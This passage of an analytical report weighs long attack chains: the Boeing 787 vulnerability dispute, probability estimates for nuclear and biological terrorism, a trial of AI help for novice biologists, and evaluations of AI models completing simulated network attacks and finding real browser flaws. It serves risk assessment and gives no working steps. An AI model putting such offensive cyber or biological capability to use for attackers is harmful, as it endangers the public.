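Boeing and Honeywell, which had written the software, agreed that the flaws existed. Boeing gave two separate reasons for not worrying about them. It said that its engineers had tried to exploit the flaws and could not produce a working proof of concept. It also said that an intruder who took over the crew network still could not command the avionics, because hardware filters between the networks let data through but not instructions. ABC7 Chicago's *Boeing 787 jet entertainment system software vulnerable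 to hacking, engineer says* (2019) includes Boeing's statement that it had confirmed this in laboratories and on an aircraft.

Boeing's second reason is much better than its first. Failing to write an exploit in a few weeks is weak evidence that none can be written, for reasons given in Dullien's work on weird machines. If the filter does block every command, it would break the chain however good the exploit was. Boeing needs to be right about only one of the two reasons for the attack to fail.

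But nobody outside could check either reason. Boeing did not tell IOActive which version of the software it had tested, and it would not describe the filters or its other defences. Santamarta writes in Reversemode's *The guy with rudimentary tools who hyped things* (2022) that he signed a confidentiality agreement to have technical discussions with Boeing, but that none followed. Boeing complained that he had used "rudimentary tools" and ignored its verified results. Santamarta replied that nobody had ever shown him what he had got wrong.

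The FAA said it was satisfied with the assessment, which should carry some weight, but it doesn't disclose details of manufacturers' protections. Reversemode also quotes a review in which FAA officials said their inspectors do not look through system diagrams for security problems and instead rely on the applicant to explain them. The FAA's approval may therefore depend heavily on Boeing's own account. The agency added that no airline had reported an accident or incident of this kind. That is reassuring, but it is weak evidence about whether the attack could work, because perhaps nobody has tried it.

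Schneier said he would bet money that Boeing was wrong. He may have been thinking of how often companies are wrong about such things, which is a reasonable basis for a bet but isn't evidence about the filters. On the public record, Boeing's evidence is the better kind because it comes from a real aircraft, but outsiders have to take it on trust. They can check Santamarta's evidence, but it stops before the disputed step. IOActive asked for a capable third party to repeat the tests safely, which would have addressed the disagreement directly.

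### Not demonstrated, or refuted?

A refutation needs a claim that is specific enough to test. Soltan and colleagues described their attacker, their grid and their results, so another team could change one assumption and see what happened. Ruiu shared his data, but other researchers could not reproduce what he described, and Bloomberg published nothing that they could test. IOActive's attack paths were specific, but the people with an aircraft to test them on kept the details private. Of the four chains, only the appliance attack has received anything like a public refutation, which comes from a simulation and applies only to particular versions of the attack.

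The other three remain undemonstrated. As with Apple's Gatekeeper, how much that counts against a claim depends on how likely evidence was to turn up if the claim were true, and Bayes' rule puts a number on it. The probability that a claim is true after a search finds nothing is

P(true) × P(nothing found if true) / P(nothing found).

Suppose someone gives the Supermicro story an even chance at first, and thinks that if it were true there would be an 80% chance of a photograph of a chip by now. If the story is false there will be no genuine photograph. Without one, the probability falls to

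(0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.17.

Suppose the same person gives the 787 attack a 50% chance of being possible, but thinks that if it were possible, there is only a 5% chance that anyone would have demonstrated it in public, because so few people can get an aircraft to test. The lack of a demonstration then lowers the probability only from 50% to 49%.

These percentages are invented, and people will disagree about the real ones. Schneier's argument about the photograph is strong if the chips were on thousands of boards, but much weaker if spies altered a few boards for chosen customers and then removed them.

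Refuting one chain also doesn't show that the attacker can't reach the same goal another way. If Boeing's filters work, they rule out only the route through the crew network. Believing that some attack on an aircraft must be possible is likewise no reason to believe in this one.

### Why the cases don't give a success rate

All eight cases in this report were chosen because they are well known and instructive, so they can't be used to estimate how often plausible attack chains eventually work. Four of them worked (MD5, Rowhammer, the poisoned NUL byte and the hacked Jeep) and the four in this section failed or were never shown, but a different choice of examples could produce almost any success rate.

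Published cases are a biased sample even if nobody picks them to make a point, because a researcher who spends six months failing to take over a car usually gets none of the recognition, such as a conference talk or a film, that success brings. Huang and colleagues could publish a negative result partly because it contradicted a famous positive one.

Santamarta's earlier work is an exception. In 2018 he suspected that an attacker could endanger an airliner by interfering with its satellite antenna. He did the calculations, found that the industry's existing protections made this a dead end, and said so in his paper and talk. By his account, an aviation industry group still cited him in congressional hearings as a researcher who had sensationalised a claim that he could hack a plane, which may give other researchers a reason not to publish their dead ends.

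Successes can stay hidden too, as Flame's forged certificate did for two years. In 2016, a team led by the US Department of Homeland Security carried out what it called a "remote, non-cooperative, penetration" of a Boeing 757 on the ground. IOActive reports that the technical details were still classified in 2019, while Boeing insisted that the test had found no vulnerabilities in any of its aircraft. It is therefore unclear whether to count the test as a success or a failure.

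Selective publication can make predicted attack chains look much more or less successful than they are. Suppose researchers predict 100 chains, and attackers or testers complete 20 of them. If 15 of the successes and 10 of the 80 failures become public, the published success rate is 60% (15 of 25). If instead 18 of the successes stay secret and researchers publish 20 of the failures, the published rate is 9% (2 of 22). The true rate is 20% in both scenarios, but someone who sees only the published cases can't tell whether the rate they see is too high or too low.

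It is also unclear how many predictions to count. Soltan and colleagues studied five variations of their attack, one of which aims to raise the grid's operating costs rather than cause a blackout. These could count as one prediction or five. The count can also change over time, because a chain that has not been demonstrated may be demonstrated later. A tally made in 2014 would have listed Rowhammer as undemonstrated.

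To measure a meaningful success rate, someone would have to choose the predictions before knowing the results. They could take every attack presented at one conference in one year, write down who was supposed to be able to carry it out and against what, and check all of them ten years later. This would remove the bias towards famous cases, though it would still miss attacks that succeeded in secret.

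Figures for the share of published software flaws that attackers go on to exploit would also be useful, but they cover individual flaws rather than whole chains. Attackers may use a flaw every day without ever combining it with the other steps in a predicted chain. A low share could also mean that attackers had enough other flaws to choose from, rather than that most flaws were useless to them.

The missing information is easy to collect in a simulation. Shekari and colleagues could work out how often the basic appliance attack succeeds because they recorded every simulated attempt, including the many from which the grid recovered. But their success rate applies to a model grid and assumes the attacker already controls the appliances, so an electricity company can't use it to estimate how likely anyone is to gain that control.

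## What do disputes over nuclear and biological terrorism teach about long chains?

Shekari and colleagues could attack a simulated power grid repeatedly and count how many attempts failed. Nobody can run such trials for nuclear or biological terrorism, and no terrorist group has ever set off a nuclear weapon. Analysts have instead estimated the chance of each step and multiplied those estimates, and some of their answers differ by a factor of about a billion.

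### Twenty barriers

Mueller (2010), in *Atomic Obsession*, makes the best-known argument that nuclear terrorism is very unlikely. The book opens with nuclear predictions that failed. In 1960 a distinguished commentator said it was certain that several nuclear weapons would go off within ten years, and in 1974 a scientist expected a deadly nuclear explosion every four or five years. Mueller doubts that any terrorist group really wants a bomb, and thinks a group that tried to get one would have a "vanishingly small" chance of success.

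To support this, Mueller lists twenty barriers and argues that an atomic terrorist would have to pass every one. If the chance of passing each barrier is 50%, the chance of passing all of them is 0.5^20, or just under one in a million. If the chance for each barrier is one in three, the chance of passing all of them is about one in 3.5 billion.

The result depends heavily on the figure chosen for each barrier and on how many barriers the analyst counts.

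| Chance at each barrier | Twenty barriers | Ten barriers |
|---|---|---|
| One in three | One in 3.5 billion | One in 59,000 |
| 50% | One in a million | One in 1,000 |
| 80% | 1.2% | 11% |
| 90% | 12% | 35% |

When no one is publicly known to have passed a barrier, choosing between a 50% and a 90% chance of passing it is mostly guesswork. Over twenty barriers, that choice changes the chance of passing them all from about one in a million to about one in eight.

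The multiple-stage fallacy applies here too, because the number of barriers depends partly on how an analyst groups the obstacles. An analyst who grouped the same obstacles under ten broader headings, and still thought 50% sounded about right for each, would get a final figure a thousand times higher.

Differences between groups, like those between the experts and novices in the five-step attack, matter even more over twenty barriers. Suppose 99 groups in 100 have a one in three chance at each barrier, and the other has a 90% chance. The average chance at each barrier is 33.9%, and raising that to the twentieth power gives about one in 2.5 billion. But the true chance that a group picked at random passes all twenty is about one in 820, nearly all of it due to the one capable group.

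Repeated attempts make less difference. At 50% per barrier, a hundred independent attempts would still have only about a one in 10,000 chance of succeeding even once. If Mueller is badly wrong, it is most likely because the barriers are easier for some group than he supposes, or because passing one makes the next easier.

### The case for taking the threat seriously

Matthew Bunn and Anthony Wier, then both at Harvard, made the opposing case in 2006. They agreed that a nuclear attack would be among the hardest for terrorists to carry out, but argued that a capable, well-organised group that had overcome the main obstacle could plausibly manage the rest.

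Bunn and Wier's claim is about conditional probabilities. A group that has passed the hardest barrier probably has money, discipline and skilled members, which would also help it pass the later ones. But not every later chance rises, because a longer operation involves more people and gives the police more time to find one who will talk.

In the same year, Bunn published a numerical model of the risk. *Nuclear terrorism and virtual risk* (Downes and Hobbs, 2017) reports that the model put the chance of a nuclear terrorist attack somewhere in the world at 29% over the next decade. For a single attempt facing twenty equal barriers to have that chance of success, it would need a 94% chance of passing each one.

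The evidence for some of Bunn's inputs was thin. He put the chance that a group would try one particular route at about 30% a year, and the chance that an attempt would succeed at 20%. Downes and Hobbs point out that the relevant experience consisted of two groups, Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda, and neither had succeeded. Bunn acknowledged this and invited readers who disagreed with his numbers to substitute their own.

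The decade then passed without an attack. That favours Mueller only slightly, because the chance of no attack was 71% under Bunn's model. Someone who initially thought a 29% risk and a negligible one equally likely to be the right estimate should have lowered their confidence in the 29% estimate from 50% to 42%. Settling the question this way would take several more decades without an attack, and the risk would presumably change in the meantime.

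### Estimates a billion times apart

Published estimates of the annual chance of nuclear terrorism run from one in three billion to more than one in two, according to Downes and Hobbs. The low figure is Mueller's, and the high one comes from the Harvard political scientist Graham Allison.

The two figures aren't quite comparable. In his 2004 book, Allison called an attack on America more likely than not in the decade ahead, or about 7% a year. Mueller's multiplication gives the chance that one attempt succeeds, so converting it to an annual figure requires an estimate of how many groups try each year. If there were one attempt a year, Allison's figure would still be about 200 million times Mueller's.

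Downes and Hobbs think better estimates would not close the gap. They draw on the geographer John Adams, who describes three kinds of risk. People can perceive some risks directly, such as a hot stove, and others only through science, such as cholera in drinking water. Adams calls a risk virtual when there is too little evidence for scientists to agree on it. Downes and Hobbs put both an invasion by hostile aliens and nuclear terrorism in this third group.

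They start from the two usual ways of getting a probability. One is to count past events, as insurers do with road accidents when they charge young male drivers more. The other, for someone who has no such record, is to give a personal degree of belief based on similar events that have been counted. For nuclear terrorism, the similar events are so few and so different that an expert has hardly anything to start from. More skill at handling probabilities doesn't help, because the expert lacks information about the world.

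They also object to event trees, the diagrams behind Bunn's estimate and many others. An event tree starts with an initial event, such as a group's decision to attack, and branches at each later event, with a probability on every branch. Engineers developed the method for systems such as nuclear reactors, whose parts fail at measurable rates. Terrorists, unlike reactor parts, adapt to defenses. After airports installed metal detectors, hijackings fell, but terrorists turned to hostage-taking and assassination, and about as many civilians died.

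The method is also partly circular. To fill in the tree, an analyst has to estimate how likely a group is to choose each branch. Those choices depend on the group's whole plan, including what it expects to happen later, and that plan is what the analyst hoped to learn from the tree. The US National Research Council made the same objection in 2008 to the government's assessment of bioterrorism risk, saying that the probabilities of an adversary's choices should be outputs of the analysis, not inputs.

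Downes and Hobbs conclude that numerical estimates of the likelihood of nuclear terrorism are misleading. They are persuasive about single figures such as 29%, which look far more exact than the evidence allows. But a government that spends billions of dollars on prevention is acting as if the risk were above some level, even if no one writes that level down. The comparison with aliens is also too strong, because researchers can study real terrorist groups, thefts and police records. A very wide range would be a fairer summary of this evidence than a single figure or no figure.

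Downes and Hobbs do think the models are useful for showing where experts disagree. If Bunn and Mueller both filled in the same tree, they might differ slightly at every step, or they might agree on nineteen steps and differ by a factor of a thousand on the remaining one. In the second case, researchers would know what to study next. Downes and Hobbs therefore recommend asking groups of experts instead of individuals, and modelling the parts of the problem separately.

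### The chain as a plan for defence

Michael Levi's book *On Nuclear Terrorism* uses the long chain differently, to assess how all the defences would perform together, as layers of one system, against many kinds of attacker. No single layer has to be very good for the system to stop most plots. If a plot has to get through five independent layers and each stops only 30% of the plots that reach it, about 17% of plots will get through all five.

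This use avoids much of the dispute about the overall probability. If a new measure halves the attacker's chance at one step without changing the others, it halves the chance of the whole attack, whether that chance was one in ten or one in a million. Mueller and Bunn could therefore agree about which of two measures reduces the risk more. They would still disagree about whether either was worth the money, because halving a one-in-a-million chance is hardly worth paying for.

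The comparison also depends on attackers continuing to use the same route. If they can avoid the improved layer, as terrorists avoided the metal detectors, the measure will be much less effective than calculated. Levi advises preparing for a wide range of approaches instead of one typical plot. A defender who follows this advice will value layers that are hard to avoid, even if each catches fewer people.

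### A few strong actors or many weak ones?

Analysts of biological terrorism have a related dispute over whom to worry about. A government has far more money and expertise than an angry student, but there are far more angry students. Sandberg and Nelson (2020) built a simple risk chain model to compare them in *Who Should We Fear More*.

Each actor in the model has a level of power, which stands for resources and ability, and has to pass N steps. The chance of passing a step follows an S-shaped curve, close to zero for the weakest actors and close to one for the strongest. The number of actors follows a power law, so there are very many weak ones and very few strong ones. If f(x) is the number of actors with power x, and s(x) is their chance at each step, the number of successes to expect from them is proportional to

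f(x) × s(x)^N.

Powerful actors are far rarer than weak ones, but they are more likely to succeed at each step of an attack. With enough steps, even a small advantage at each one compounds until it outweighs their smaller numbers. Sandberg and Nelson find that if an attack did occur, a powerful actor would probably be responsible. As the number of necessary steps falls, weak actors can quickly become the more likely source.

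A simplified version with invented numbers shows the switch. Suppose 10 strong actors each have a 90% chance of completing each step, 10,000 weak actors each have a 30% chance, and every actor tries once. In the last row, one of the five steps is much harder, with a 50% chance for strong actors and a 0.1% chance for weak ones.

| Chain | Expected successes by strong actors | Expected successes by weak actors | Share by strong actors |
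|---|---|---|---|
| Ten equal steps | 3.5 | 0.06 | 98% |
| Five equal steps | 5.9 | 24 | 20% |
| Five steps, one much harder | 3.3 | 0.08 | 98% |

The last row matches another of their findings, that the most difficult step is the main limit on what actors can do. In this example, a tool that made the other four steps certain could not raise a weak actor's chance of success above one in 1,000. But if all 10,000 weak actors had that chance, ten would be expected to succeed, compared with five strong actors. A single hard step therefore keeps weak actors out only if it is hard enough that, given how many of them there are, even one success is unlikely.

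Montague (2023), in *Towards a Grand Unified Threat Model of Biotechnology*, argues that one step is tens of thousands or even tens of millions of times harder than the steps before it, and that advances in biotechnology and AI do not make it easier. If so, only well-resourced actors who mean to do harm could cause a worldwide biological disaster. If each weak actor had a one in ten million chance of completing that step, 10,000 of them would together have only about a one in 1,000 chance of even one success, assuming every other step was trivial.

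The argument depends on that multiplier, which is a theoretical judgment. Montague starts from the lack of empirical data. His claim covers only the most extreme outcomes, so it offers little reassurance about smaller attacks. He also says the 2020 paper found that weak actors pose most of the danger. Sandberg and Nelson's own summary gives that result only for chains with few steps, so the two papers' conclusions are closer than Montague suggests.

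The risk chain model estimates who would probably be behind an attack if one happened, but not how likely an attack is. It assumes the steps are independent once an actor's power is fixed, so nothing an actor learns at one step helps with the next. It also treats power as a single quantity, though a rich group without scientists and a scientist without money would struggle at different steps. The two might also join forces, and counting them separately would miss that danger.

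Even so, the result matters for deciding which attackers to focus on. Mauroni's *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech* quotes a recent article by Cassidy Nelson, one of the model's authors, and Rebecca Hersman, a former director of the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency. They complain that work on AI and biological risk concentrates on a lone terrorist with a virus and neglects governments and organised groups. If chains are still long, that emphasis is misplaced. It makes more sense if AI removes steps or makes several of them much easier for people with few resources.

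### Instructions are not skill

The most common argument that weak actors will fail is that they lack tacit knowledge, the know-how that people gain by doing a job and can't fully write down. A recipe can tell a novice baker to let the dough rise until it is ready, but the novice may not recognise when that is. An experienced baker sees at once that the dough needs another hour and can usually guess why.

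Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's research on past biological weapons programmes is relevant to composition arguments. She argues that biological weapons are difficult, slow and expensive to develop, and that even large investments have rarely achieved the expected results. Living organisms are sensitive to their surroundings and to how people handle them, so they behave unpredictably. In her view, the greatest barrier is access to people with specialised knowledge, and how a programme is organised and managed determines whether they can use that knowledge together.

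On this account, published instructions for every step of a chain would not give a reader the whole chain. Each set is written as if the previous step had gone well. Someone who can't tell a good result from a slightly spoiled one will carry the mistake forward, and may not discover it until several steps later, without knowing where it arose. The problem resembles the gap between GitHub's browser and phone flaws, except that a programmer usually finds out within seconds that two pieces of software don't fit together.

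The historical evidence is weaker than it looks, because the programmes on record had none of today's tools. Revill and Jefferson argue that information and communications technology has already made some aspects of tacit knowledge easier to pass on. For example, a film can show a hand movement that no manual describes, and a novice can now send an AI model a photograph of a failed result and ask what went wrong.

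Opinions differ on how far this goes. Olvera, in *Tacit Knowledge*, argues that laboratory skill comes from hands-on mentorship and includes memory for movements and sensations that current AI training doesn't capture. *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026) asks whether AI lowers the barrier or only supplies more knowledge that was already written down. Until recently there was hardly any evidence either way, because the few hands-on studies were short or had ten participants or fewer.

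### A trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger experiment. The research group Active Site recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. It randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked without teachers on five laboratory tasks that together model a longer workflow in virology. The staff who judged the results didn't know who had used AI.

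The main question was how many people would complete all three of the core tasks.

| Outcome | With AI | Internet only | Ratio | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 0.79 | 95% interval 0.24 to 2.62 |
| Most often completed core task | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 | P = 0.059 |
| Same task, regular attenders only | 79.7% | 62.5% | 1.28 | P = 0.025 |
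| A typical task, pooled estimate | | | 1.42 | 95% interval 0.74 to 2.62 |

The P values give the chance of seeing at least as large an advantage for AI if AI made no difference. Only the result for regular attenders is statistically significant at the usual threshold of 0.05, and analysts generally put less weight on results from a subset of participants.

These results don't show that AI made no difference. The interval for the whole workflow is consistent with AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters or multiplying it by 2.6. The organisers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but the actual rates were far lower. With so few successes, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

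People with AI also tended to get further before they failed. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on every step except the final step of one task. They estimate an 81% to 96% probability, depending on the task, that AI helped people progress. This matters if novices could keep trying for longer than eight weeks, since someone who gets most of the way is presumably more likely to finish eventually.

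The trial also shows that success at one task is a poor predictor of success at all of them. In the AI group, 53 people completed the easiest core task, but only four completed all three. The benefits of AI did not clearly multiply across tasks either. If AI made success at each of three independent tasks 1.42 times as likely, it would make completing all three nearly three times as likely. The trial's pooled model estimates that AI made completing the core sequence 1.32 times as likely, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35.

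Even the four people who completed all three core tasks did not demonstrate the whole chain end to end. The organisers supplied a working laboratory, split the workflow into separate tasks and simplified some of them. Participants never had to join the results into one continuous run, the step Ouagrham-Gormley would expect to give them the most trouble. But they also worked only four hours a day, could not study the tasks at home and could not ask anyone for help, limits that a determined group would not face.

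### Why the tests and the laboratory disagree

AI models had looked much more useful in written tests. METR (2026), which evaluates AI systems, notes that OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. The novices in the trial could use that model.

AI also helped novices much more with work done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices eight sets of biological problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). The uplift is therefore well established for computer-based problems but still uncertain for laboratory work.

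Tacit knowledge is the obvious explanation, and some of the trial's evidence supports it. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video shows how to do something. Over the eight weeks, people with AI also became less convinced that it was helping, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

But a later analysis suggests that bad advice was part of the problem. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) re-examined the AI group's conversations and notebooks for one of the hardest tasks. Before starting the lab work, participants had to make some choices they could settle entirely at a computer. The original analysis had counted 56 people as choosing correctly. Only 12 of them (21%) completed the task, so it looked as though most had failed for lack of practical skill.

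The notebooks showed that many of the 56 had asked for the right items along with several wrong ones, and then used the wrong ones. By the new count, only 29 people had a workable plan. Twelve of those 29 (41%) succeeded, so the practical part may have been about half the obstacle it had seemed, and the planning a greater one.

The 41% may be too high for novices in general, because the people who chose correctly may also have been more careful or talented. Those who chose wrongly might have done worse at the bench even with a correct plan. Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can know how the others would have done.

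### What newer models may change

The trial tested the leading models of mid-2025, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, Google's Gemini 2.5 series and OpenAI's o3, with their safety classifiers switched off. Participants got GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 only in the last few weeks. Newer models have since overtaken all of these. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as a worst-case estimate for the most advanced AI.

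Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants, and that they handle badly worded questions better. Better handling of such questions may matter as much as avoiding the mistakes, since a novice often doesn't know what to ask. A new trial could well find more uplift, but how much more is hard to predict, because correcting the advice would move more people on to the practical work, where most of those with a sound plan still failed.

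Tests of newer models suggest that they are still bad at deciding what to do next, which is a large part of linking steps. In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) gave AI agents the records of 20 real decisions in drug discovery and genomics, without the laboratory's conclusion, and asked for the next step. The best two, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the criteria. They interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one.

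The criteria reflect one laboratory's decisions, so an agent could lose marks for a different but sensible choice. The agents also did better with a one-sentence hint, which suggests they had the necessary knowledge but didn't apply it. An experienced scientist could often supply the hint, but a novice usually couldn't. If this is right, AI may for now do more for people who already have some skill, and the risk chain model would give more weight to the stronger actors.

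Other work from late 2026 also separates knowledge from laboratory practice. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduces a test of 100 routine tasks, because tests based on images chosen for scientific papers may miss the failed experiments and conflicting observations of ordinary work. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, which found that researchers use AI a great deal but get less help from it in the laboratory. Because these researchers are trained scientists, inexperience can't be the only reason AI helps them less there.

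Even a precise measure of uplift would not give the probability of an attack. GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* tries to estimate that probability from uplift, using historical cases, expert estimates and the record of comparable events. This raises the same difficulties as the nuclear debate, including how many people would try and how similar they would be to those on record. Some AI companies have adopted safeguards as a precaution while the probability remains uncertain. A trial can at least replace one guess in the chain with a measurement. In this trial, specialists and experienced forecasters predicted that 27% of the AI group would complete the core tasks, but only 5% did.

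## Do tests of single steps predict how AI systems perform on whole attacks?

In the virology trial, doing well at one task did not guarantee completing all three. Hacking by AI systems is easier to study because testers can copy a simulated network and let the same model attack it repeatedly. They can also give the model separate tasks that resemble the steps of an attack. When the same model has been tested both ways, its scores on single tasks have poorly predicted how often it completes a whole attack.

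### Three levels of test

Irregular, a company that measures how well AI models can hack, describes three levels of test in *CyScenarioBench*. A task-level test covers one skill, like turning the copied key in the jeweller's back door. A path-level test covers a sequence of steps along one branch of an attack tree, so the model has to plan ahead and remember what it has found. A campaign-level test simulates the whole attack. In the burglary, the thief could try the back door, the skylight or the clerk without knowing which would work, and might meet the guard on the way.

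Many task-level tests are capture-the-flag challenges, in which the model must find a short piece of text hidden on a computer system. These are cheap to run and easy to mark. Tests of whole attacks use cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) explains that the AI Security Institute moved from public challenges to its own ranges because the challenges were unrealistic, too simple for advanced models and poor at representing defensive monitoring.

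Ranges take far more work to build than single tasks, and each run is long, so testers usually do only a few runs. gentic.news reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 71.4% on the institute's expert single tasks and completed its 32-step range in 2 of 10 attempts. Claude Mythos Preview scored 68.6% and completed the range in 3 of 10. The two models were about equal at both levels, since a difference of one run in ten could easily be luck. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* gives GPT-5.5 three successes instead of two, and reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview had six.

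### Google DeepMind's framework

*A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025) was an early attempt to reason from single steps to whole attacks. The Google DeepMind researchers started with more than 12,000 recorded instances of people trying to use AI in cyberattacks. An instance could be as minor as researching a published flaw, so the total is not a count of separate attacks. From these records and other data on past attacks, the researchers chose seven common types of attack, including phishing, malware and attacks that overwhelm a service with traffic.

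For each type, they looked for bottlenecks, using records of real breaches and experts' estimates of what each phase had cost attackers. They then chose tests of the skills needed at those bottlenecks. The aim was to measure how much an AI model could reduce an attacker's costs, much as economists measure inflation by tracking the price of a basket of goods.

Suppose an attack costs £100,000, including £80,000 for experts to find a flaw and £5,000 for writing convincing emails. A model that writes the emails for free cuts the total cost by 5%, while one that halves the cost of finding the flaw cuts it by 40%. The same test score can therefore matter much more at one step than at another. A lower cost can also bring in attackers who couldn't previously afford to try.

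Test scores are hard to convert into estimates of how much effort an attacker would save. A model that solves 40% of the challenges about avoiding detection does not necessarily reduce the effort of avoiding detection by 40%. The attacker might save nothing if an expert still had to check every answer, or save nearly all the effort if failed attempts had no consequences. Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues propose measuring completion time and the expertise required, but they mainly report the shares of challenges solved.

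Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues tested an experimental version of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash on 50 unpublished challenges, allowing it 30 commands for each. It solved 11, including four of the eight easy ones but only one of the 12 hard ones. It often made small errors in commands, which were especially harmful in tasks with several steps, or got stuck repeating minor variations of a failed approach. They concluded that the model could not give attackers breakthrough capabilities.

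That conclusion was reasonable for the model tested, but newer models have far surpassed it, and the order of difficulty has changed. Gemini solved about 6% of the challenges on exploiting flaws and 40% of those on evading detection. Those challenges came from Pattern Labs (now Irregular), which gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra tasks of the same general kinds in 2026. GPT-6 Astra succeeded every time at finding and exploiting flaws, but only about half the time at evading detection. The comparison is inexact because the individual challenges may have differed. Still, a defender who had counted on exploitation remaining the attacker's bottleneck would have been wrong within about a year.

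### Irregular's results for two models

Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares that model with the older GPT-5.6 Sol on single tasks, on whole scenarios, and on real, current software and hardware. The first four rows below show average success rates.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Single tasks: simulated network attacks | 94% | 100% |
| Single tasks: finding and exploiting flaws | 85% | 100% |
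| Single tasks: evading detection | 51% | 52% |
| Whole scenarios | 27% | 59% |
| Challenges on real systems | 34 of 226 | 86 of 226 |

The fall from 94% to 27% doesn't measure how much joining steps lowers the success rate, because the single tasks were not the scenarios' own steps. A scenario might need several exploits and no evasion, or its individual steps might be harder. To measure the effect of joining, a tester would have to test each step of one scenario separately, starting from a perfect result at the step before. If the product of those success rates were well above the success rate for complete runs, the difference would show how much the model lost by working with its own earlier results.

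A composition argument can be badly wrong without such a test. Multiplying the three task scores overestimates GPT-5.6 Sol's performance on whole-attack scenarios (0.94 × 0.85 × 0.51, or 41%, against an actual 27%) and underestimates GPT-6 Astra's (52% against an actual 59%).

It would also have missed most of the improvement. The scenario success rate more than doubled while the evasion score barely moved, so evasion was presumably not what had stopped GPT-5.6 Sol in most scenarios. The other two task scores were already too high to rise much.

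When success rates on single steps are high, small differences between them can greatly change how often a long chain succeeds. If each of 32 independent steps succeeds 94% of the time, the whole chain succeeds 14% of the time. At 99% per step, it succeeds 72% of the time. Irregular used 22 single tasks, which is too few to measure such differences reliably. Two models could both score close to 100% on those tasks and perform very differently on a range.

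An average also hides differences between scenarios. GPT-6 Astra succeeded at least once on nine of the ten scenarios, averaging about 66% on those nine, and never succeeded on the tenth. An attacker who can retry will probably succeed on all nine eventually, but there is no evidence yet that retrying would help with the tenth.

The tests on real systems had no planted flaws, and GPT-6 Astra found several flaws that nobody had previously reported. In one case, it took control of part of a common web browser. This is a strong result for that step, but the testers had switched off the browser's sandbox, so they didn't test whether the model could escape it. Irregular acknowledges that a complete attack would also need a sandbox escape, which GitHub's researcher had to add to the Android chain.

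### Do task-only tests underestimate the risk?

Irregular says that models commonly do well at individual tasks but fail at putting them in order or recovering from their own errors. It concludes that task-only tests conceal these failures and "therefore underestimate operational risk". But concealing these failures seems to make the tests overestimate risk, because someone who sees only the task scores won't know that a model can't join the tasks together.

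Task-only tests can still underestimate risk for other reasons. A capture-the-flag challenge may have only one solution, whereas a real network may offer several routes, and the model needs only one of them. A newer model may also be much better at joining steps even though its task scores hardly change. An analyst who looked only at the evasion score in Irregular's results would have seen an improvement of one percentage point.

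Irregular's own scoring system treats joining as an extra difficulty, which fits the view that task scores overstate what a model can do. In Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE+*, experts rate the difficulty of each step in a scenario, usually from 0 to 10. They also rate orchestration, the work of planning the operation and holding it together. With n steps rated s₁ to sₙ, the difficulty of the scenario is

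orchestration / 5 + ln(e^s₁ + e^s₂ + … + e^sₙ − (n − 1)).

Each extra point represents a large increase in difficulty, so the hardest step contributes most to the score. Ten steps rated 3 give a score of 5.3 before orchestration. If one of them rises to 7, the score rises to 7.1, and the other nine steps account for only 0.1 of that. The hardest step is therefore close to a bottleneck, whereas if probabilities are multiplied, nine fairly easy steps can lower the result as much as one hard step.

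Irregular applied the system to a ten-step exercise based on the methods of APT29, a hacking group that many attribute to Russia's foreign intelligence service. The hardest step scored 3.4 and the whole scenario 5.4. Orchestration accounted for 0.84 of the two-point difference, and the other steps for the rest.

The ratings describe difficulty for people, and different things may be hard for a model. On Irregular's real systems, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 14% of the challenges rated easy and 17% of those rated hard. The formula also limits orchestration to two points, which Irregular describes as its current best estimate. The system is useful for describing a test, but only running the test would show whether a model can pass it.

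### Zero Energy

The AI Security Institute had expected Zero Energy, its hardest range, to remain difficult for some time. It had spent five months designing, building and securing the range with help from the security company SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre had helped review the design. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) explains that the range was meant to test whether a model could find its own way through a company network with no deliberately planted route.

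The institute gave each model a goal and no further instructions. Constantin (2026) gives the main results in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*.

| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful runs | None | 11 of 11 completed | 12 of 12 |
| Median time to succeed | None succeeded | 42.6 hours | 15.4 hours |
| Median cost | None succeeded | $429 | $168 |

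A twelfth GPT-6 Astra run ended early because of an unrelated fault. The fastest GPT-6.2 Astra run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The institute said the two successful models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which it had not seen models do on its earlier ranges.

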